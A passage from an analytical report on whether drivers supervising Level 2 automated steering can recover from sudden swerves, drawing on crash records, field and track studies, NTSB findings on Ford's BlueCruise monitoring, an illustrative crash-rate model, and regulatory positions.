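| TuSimple, Tucson, April 2022 | 65 mph | Commanded swerve | Unknown; about 1.5 s to the barrier in the example | Safety driver took the wheel | Truck touched the barrier; nobody hurt |
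| Tesla, Mountain View, February 2018 | Unknown | Steered towards the gore | Unknown | Hands on the wheel; steering corrected two seconds later | No crash |
| Tesla, Mountain View, March 2018 | 62 to 71 mph | Steered into the gore | 5.9 s to impact | None | Driver died |
| Tesla, Pattonsburg, April 2025 | 73 mph logged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hit a guardrail; driver died |
| Tesla, Vinemont, December 2025 | 55 mph logged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hit trees; driver died |
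| Tesla, Katy, June 2026 | Over 70 mph | No steering error established | Unknown | Pressed the accelerator fully | Hit a house; an occupant died |
| Tesla, Vineland, August 2026 | None in the police account | Unknown | Unknown | Lost control, according to police | Crossed the median; another driver died |

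## Whether supervision can be the only safeguard

Most drivers who recovered from deliberately introduced steering faults were paying attention when the car went off course. On an ordinary trip, a fault can occur while the driver is reading a message. The value of supervision therefore depends partly on how often drivers are watching the road and on whether an attentive driver can recover.

### How attention declines as the automation proves reliable

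More reliable automation is harder to supervise. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car that should stop at stop signs. If it misses half of them, the driver stays ready to brake. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it runs the thousandth. People come to over-trust a system that behaves well and respond more slowly when it fails, which researchers call automation complacency. A driver whose car swerves once in many thousands of miles also gets almost no practice at correcting a swerve.

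Drivers can become more distracted within weeks. In one field trial, volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for a month with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were over twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. They were over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when driving manually.

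A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to new groups of 10, 10 and 9 people, and the pattern was less clear. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one group was about equally likely to do things other than drive in the first and second halves of the month, but was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers linked Pilot Assist to more distraction in all three groups.

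Drivers also learn what it takes to silence a warning. In a separate trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they drove over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 3 miles. They responded in about 3 seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. A nudge shows that a hand is on the wheel but doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road.

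These samples are small, and other researchers have found less cause for concern. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes an earlier four-week study in which drivers did not do other things more often or spend more time looking away when they used Level 2 features. They used their phones whether the automation was on or off. Trust may explain some of the difference between people. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), those who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

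### Drivers who saw the hazard and did not act

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to respond. Pipkorn and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that appeared to drive itself reliably for 30 minutes on a test track at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 m away. The test car did not brake or warn the driver, who had about 3 seconds to act.

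Twenty-one people hit the object, although all but one participant looked at the road continuously for the last 2 seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered.

Drivers who reported high trust in the automation were more likely to crash. Of the 46 people who said afterwards that they had strongly trusted the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. Low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Because people gave these ratings after the event, crashing may have influenced their answers, but a follow-up analysis found that almost all who crashed had expected the car to act.

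The researchers gave 60 of the participants detailed classroom training on the system's limits, including the example of objects in the lane. In the three groups made up entirely of people with this training, 12 of 45 still hit the object.

Unlike an obstacle ahead, a swerve alerts the driver through the car's own movement. Russell and colleagues compared the two at Virginia Tech, with 96 people on a test track at 40 mph. Halfway through the session, a safety driver with a second steering wheel in the back seat either steered the car over the right lane line or let it approach a slow vehicle that was suddenly revealed, both without warning. Some participants were texting or watching a video at the time.

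In 13 cases, the participant did nothing for 6 seconds and the experimenter intervened. The published total combines lane departures with encounters with a slow vehicle, so it does not show how many of the 13 were lane departures. Participants resolved lane departures in about half the time they took to resolve the slow-vehicle encounters, which suggests that drivers respond sooner when the car itself goes off course. Some people who failed to brake for the slow vehicle said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". A driver who waits even a second to see what the car does during a sharp swerve will already be over the lane line.

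Experiencing one failure made people keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more for the rest of the session. But their stated trust in the system did not fall significantly, and nobody tested how long the change in behavior lasted.

### Hands-free recoveries on real highways

Drivers using a hands-free system on real roads usually take back the steering within a few seconds of a takeover request. In 2018 and 2019, 14 people from the Boston area each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that monitors the driver with a camera. The system issued 265 takeover requests in 5,514 miles, about one every 21 miles.

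Video was clear enough to analyse 187 of these events. Just before the request, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. They took 2.4 seconds to begin steering if their hands were off the wheel, and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. This 0.6-second difference is twice the 0.3 seconds or so assumed earlier for reaching the wheel, perhaps because a person with a hand on the wheel is also more ready to drive.

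The drivers had little reason to hurry, because Super Cruise kept centring the car until they steered. In a silent fault, even a gentle swerve of 0.5 m/s² would carry the car 1.4 m sideways in 2.4 seconds, putting it half a metre over the line.

The request also led drivers to look away from the road and at the instrument panel, apparently for an explanation. Their share of glances at the road fell from 80% to 69% and did not begin to recover for 6.1 seconds. A text message may therefore be a poor warning of a steering error, since the driver needs to look at the lane.

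Drivers also intervene without being asked. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of everyday takeovers, most drivers braked or steered before the system disengaged. This is good evidence that supervision works in everyday driving. But the dataset contains only takeovers, so it leaves out any occasion when a driver should have intervened and did not. Many of the drives also came from people who chose to install openpilot equipment and share its data, and they may be more interested in watching their cars than most owners are.

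### What a camera can and cannot check

Two crashes in 2024, which killed three people in total, showed how a driver can stop watching the road without setting off an alert from the car's camera system. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode when it hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. The steering worked normally in both crashes, so they are not evidence of whether a driver could recover from a swerve.

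The Ford's camera tracks the driver's gaze and gives an alert after 5 continuous seconds away from the road ahead. According to the NTSB, a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds resets that timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, with eyes off the road 96% of the time.

The driver in San Antonio, Texas, came close to that pattern. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked ahead three times, for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. He spent most of the remaining time looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The monitoring system rated him attentive during those 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

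The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Ford did not design the system to detect drowsiness or impairment.

The NTSB asked Ford to add up short distractions over a longer period, recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight and alert drivers sooner. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The United States has no performance standard for these systems, although the IIHS and Euro NCAP safety-rating programmes test them more strictly.

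Better monitoring would still help mainly by keeping people attentive before a fault. Once a fault begins, the camera is too slow to help. A car accelerating sideways at only 0.5 m/s² reaches the lane line in 1.9 seconds, before a 5-second timer runs out. Even a 2-second timer would protect the driver only if the distraction had started before the fault.

A camera also cannot detect whether the driver is ready to act. Most of the drivers who crashed in Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment would have passed a gaze check in the seconds before impact. Koopman argues that monitoring should develop into attention management, which would help drivers stay alert and withdraw the automation from those who do not. He also wants the car to drive more cautiously as soon as attention lapses, for example by slowing down.

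Letting drivers share the steering is another way to keep them involved. Some systems stay on when the driver makes a small correction within the lane, while others stop steering. For *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of the two types and showed them videos of their own make of car approaching a pickup truck towing a trailer that was touching the lane line or weaving across it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners of the shared-steering systems were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

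The finding reflects what people said they would do, and owners who like to steer may have chosen cars that let them. It still fits the fault experiments, in which a hand on the steering wheel helped most when the wheel itself moved.

### From reaction times to crash rates

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how reaction times, distraction and traffic combine. Suppose attentive drivers' reaction times have a median of 0.8 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This gives the long tail of slow responses that researchers usually observe. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.3, 95% of responses fall between about 0.44 and 1.44 seconds, close to the range in BMW's road test.

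If the driver must respond within time t to stay in the lane, the share of responses that come too late is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 0.8) / 0.3)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a fault of 1 m/s², the earlier formula gives the driver 0.95 seconds to respond. The expression in brackets is then 0.57, and 28% of responses are too late. About 90% are too late for a fault of 3 m/s², which allows 0.55 seconds, and about 4% for a fault of 0.5 m/s², which allows 1.34 seconds.

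Leaving the lane causes a crash only if there is something to hit. Suppose half the faults steer the car towards an empty 3 m shoulder with a barrier beyond it, and the other half steer it towards a neighbouring lane, where there is a car alongside one time in five. The swerving car can move 3.9 m before touching the barrier and 1.8 m before touching a car in the middle of the next lane. Replacing the lane margin with these distances gives the number of crashes per 1,000 faults.

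The table also includes a driver who is distracted 30% of the time, roughly the figure for the most consistently distracted Volvo group, and who takes 1 second longer to respond when distracted.

| Fault | Leaves the lane, driver always attentive | Leaves the lane, distracted 30% of the time | Crashes per 1,000 faults, always attentive | Crashes per 1,000 faults, distracted 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
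| 0.5 m/s² | 4% | 33% | 0.2 | 11 |
| 1 m/s² | 28% | 50% | 5 | 72 |
| 3 m/s² | 89% | 93% | 114 | 260 |

Distraction increases crashes proportionally most when the fault is gentle. It multiplies crashes from the 0.5 m/s² fault by about 50 but only roughly doubles crashes from the 3 m/s² fault, because many attentive drivers already react too late to prevent them. Monitoring can therefore prevent many crashes from drifts and moderate errors, but sharp swerves would still cause more than 100 crashes per 1,000 faults even with perfect attention.

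The crash rate also depends on how often the fault occurs:

crashes per mile = faults per mile × crashes per fault

A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year under automation cover 10 billion miles a year. If each kind of fault occurs once in 10 million miles, the fleet has 1,000 of each kind every year. With attentive drivers, the sharp swerves cause about 114 crashes a year, the 1 m/s² faults about five, and the 0.5 m/s² faults about one every five years. Making sharp swerves ten times rarer would prevent about 100 crashes a year, more than these drivers could prevent by paying closer attention.

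The results depend on the assumptions. People may react faster to a strong jolt than to a mild one, but even with a median reaction time of 0.5 seconds, about 38% of drivers would leave the lane in a 3 m/s² swerve. The example also assumes that every correction is instant and as strong as the fault. It leaves out overcorrection, which would add crashes among drivers who responded in time, and other drivers, who might brake or move out of the way.

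### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers hold that the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for driving it. Ford tells Mach-E owners in the car's manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." After the two fatal crashes, Ford said that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

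Their strongest evidence comes from controllability studies such as BMW's, in which every driver steered back. Witt and colleagues also found that regular users of Level 2 systems understood their role better than newcomers. Only one of the seven regular users they interviewed thought the system was responsible for the driving, compared with seven of the 11 newcomers. This suggests that some misunderstandings fade with experience.

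That evidence supports the manufacturers' position when the fault is mild and the driver is attentive. BMW's engineers deliberately excluded tired and distracted people, and the drifts they tested were at most about a third as strong as a 3 m/s² swerve.

Automated steering could make driving safer overall, even though drivers could not correct every error, if it prevented more lane departures than it caused. Independent evidence for such a benefit is weak. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking. The Level 2 systems did not lower the crash rate, and IIHS concluded that they were mainly a convenience.

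The comparison covered Nissans from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so current systems may perform better than its results suggest. Tesla publishes more recent figures for FSD, but Senator Markey's office has called them misleading. A fair comparison of crash rates has to match the roads, the drivers and the age of the cars. Roads matter because people tend to use automation on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile even without it.

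Manufacturers may not know about all the crashes involving their cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Its data-collection programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. A crash rate based on such records could be too low.

An overall crash rate can also hide a rare fault. In the earlier example, the 114 crashes in 10 billion miles, about one every 88 million miles, would be almost invisible among a fleet's ordinary crashes. Cars might be safer on average with the automation on and still have a steering defect that almost no driver could correct.

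### Koopman's case

Koopman, who classes sudden swerving as a design defect, argues that blaming the supervisor for failing to correct it amounts to demanding superhuman reactions.

The timing supports him for the sharpest faults. About nine in ten attentive drivers would leave the lane, so telling drivers to pay more attention cannot solve the problem. He also argues that a warning in the manual does not help much, because people learn what to expect from how the car behaves. Some drivers hit an object even after classroom training, which supports this argument.

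His argument is harder to apply to moderate faults, because he does not say how many drivers must fail before an error counts as a defect. The controllability grades in ISO 26262 could provide a threshold. A fault is "normally controllable" (C2) if at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm. The 85% given earlier is what a successful 20-driver test can demonstrate. If harm means leaving the lane, the 0.5 m/s² fault in the example meets the 90% threshold, with 96% of attentive drivers staying in the lane, but the 1 m/s² fault does not, with 72%.

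However, even a 2.5 m/s² swerve passes if harm means hitting the barrier beyond an empty 3 m shoulder. About 93% of attentive drivers would avoid the barrier, although about 83% would leave the lane. A manufacturer that tests its system beside a wide shoulder could therefore call a swerve controllable even though it would be deadly beside a truck. The grade is meaningful only if the test includes the worst surroundings in which the system is allowed to operate.

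A driver can still be partly at fault when a swerve is called a defect. In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB blamed both the system that steered into the gore and the distracted driver. Koopman would also ask whether the monitoring in such a crash detected the driver's inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk.

A driver can also be legally responsible while having little practical control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* examined this in a simulator with 24 people at 50 km/h. During overtaking, the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said that resistance from the wheel reduced their sense of control. All of them knew that the automation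 might fail and that they had to intervene, and they were probably more aware of this than most owners are on an ordinary trip.

### What regulators accept

UNECE takes a position between the two. UN Regulation 171 accepts a supervising driver, but only if the system monitors the driver and has limits on how sharply it may steer when working properly. Monitoring makes a gentle error much easier to catch, and the steering limits turn some sharp errors into gentler ones that a monitored driver is more likely to catch.

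The combination still leaves a gap, because the cap for lane keeping is itself 3 m/s². A system could swerve at that limit, and if the acceleration built up quickly, most of the attentive drivers in the example would leave their lane. If it built up at the permitted average jerk of 5 m/s³, they would have about 0.83 seconds to respond, and about 45% would respond too late. The rules therefore depend on their general requirement that failures stay controllable, but they set no numerical limit for it.

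US rules require less. The NTSB found that the lack of federal guidance on Level 2 systems had led to "safety-critical design gaps", and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines, including a maximum speed for each system based on its abilities. A lower speed would also help with steering faults, because the same wheel angle produces less sideways acceleration. But the NTSB can only recommend this, and its concern in these crashes was the failure to brake for stopped vehicles.

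The evidence favours using supervision as one safeguard among several. A supervising driver can recover from drifts, gentle errors and the loss of steering in a mild bend, provided that something keeps them attentive. The car itself has to prevent or interrupt sharper swerves, because no realistic improvement in attention would give most people enough time to respond.

### Do trained safety drivers do better?

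Training can probably help with moderate faults. Suppose it reduced the median reaction time to 0.6 seconds and the spread to 0.2, which are illustrative figures for an alert professional with hands on or near the wheel. The share of 1 m/s² faults that take the car out of its lane would then fall from 28% to about 1%. But in a 3 m/s² swerve, about two thirds of these drivers would still respond too late.

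Practice also improves what the driver does after reacting. BMW's trained safety drivers steadied some cars from the passenger seat, but they had the great advantage of choosing when the fault began. A safety driver testing new software does not know when, or whether, the car will swerve.

Koopman notes that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to stay attentive during boring tasks. He expects a professional driver to struggle with a sudden, dramatic swerve as well. The Tucson truck touched the barrier even though it had a trained driver and a second person watching the system.

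Selecting people with fast reactions would help only partly, because each person's response times varied considerably in Mole and colleagues' simulator. A company might gain more by keeping shifts short, requiring hands on the wheel and introducing occasional faults on a closed track to keep drivers in practice. The Virginia Tech result suggests that a single surprise can make drivers more attentive, at least for the rest of a session.

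Information given in training can also do harm. Russell and colleagues told some participants that the car's steering was highly capable and others that it was limited, regardless of how capable it really was. Those told it was highly capable had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel for most of the time just before the surprise event. A carmaker that advertises its system as nearly driverless may undo the effect of the warnings in its manual.

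### Supervisors without a steering wheel

A supervisor in the passenger seat who has only a brake or a stop button cannot steer the car back. Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph swerves with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² towards a barrier 3.9 m from its side, and the supervisor starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.8 seconds. The car hits the barrier about 1.6 seconds after the swerve begins, still travelling at about 59 mph. Braking removes nearly 30% of its kinetic energy, which could reduce injuries but would not prevent the crash.

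A button that only cuts off the automated steering would do little better. After 0.8 seconds, the car has moved almost 1 m sideways and is travelling sideways at 2.4 m/s. If the wheels then straighten, the car stops turning but keeps moving toward the barrier and hits it about 1.2 seconds later. The button would have to trigger an independent system that steers the car back into its lane. A car with a system that can do this reliably should activate it without waiting for a person to press a button.

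A remote supervisor may have a steering wheel, but video takes time to reach the desk and commands take time to travel back. If these delays total 0.3 seconds, which is again an assumption, the share of responses that come too late rises from 28% to about 76% for a 1 m/s² fault, and from 4% to about 19% for a 0.5 m/s² fault. Almost every response to a 3 m/s² fault would be too late. Unless the desk reproduces the car's motion, the supervisor also cannot feel the car lurch, which is the cue that produces the fastest reactions.

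Koopman describes a possible arrangement in which one person supervises ten cars at once and the manufacturer calls the system Level 2 to avoid the stricter laws on driverless vehicles. A supervisor who looks at each of ten screens in turn has a 90% chance of looking at the wrong one when a car swerves. Koopman argues that regulators should treat any car under remote control or supervision as an autonomous vehicle, whatever level its maker claims.

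Remote staff can still help with problems that leave time to think, such as choosing a route around a closed road after the car has stopped. A sudden steering error at highway speed is over in a second or two, so a car that relies on remote supervision has to detect and correct the error itself.
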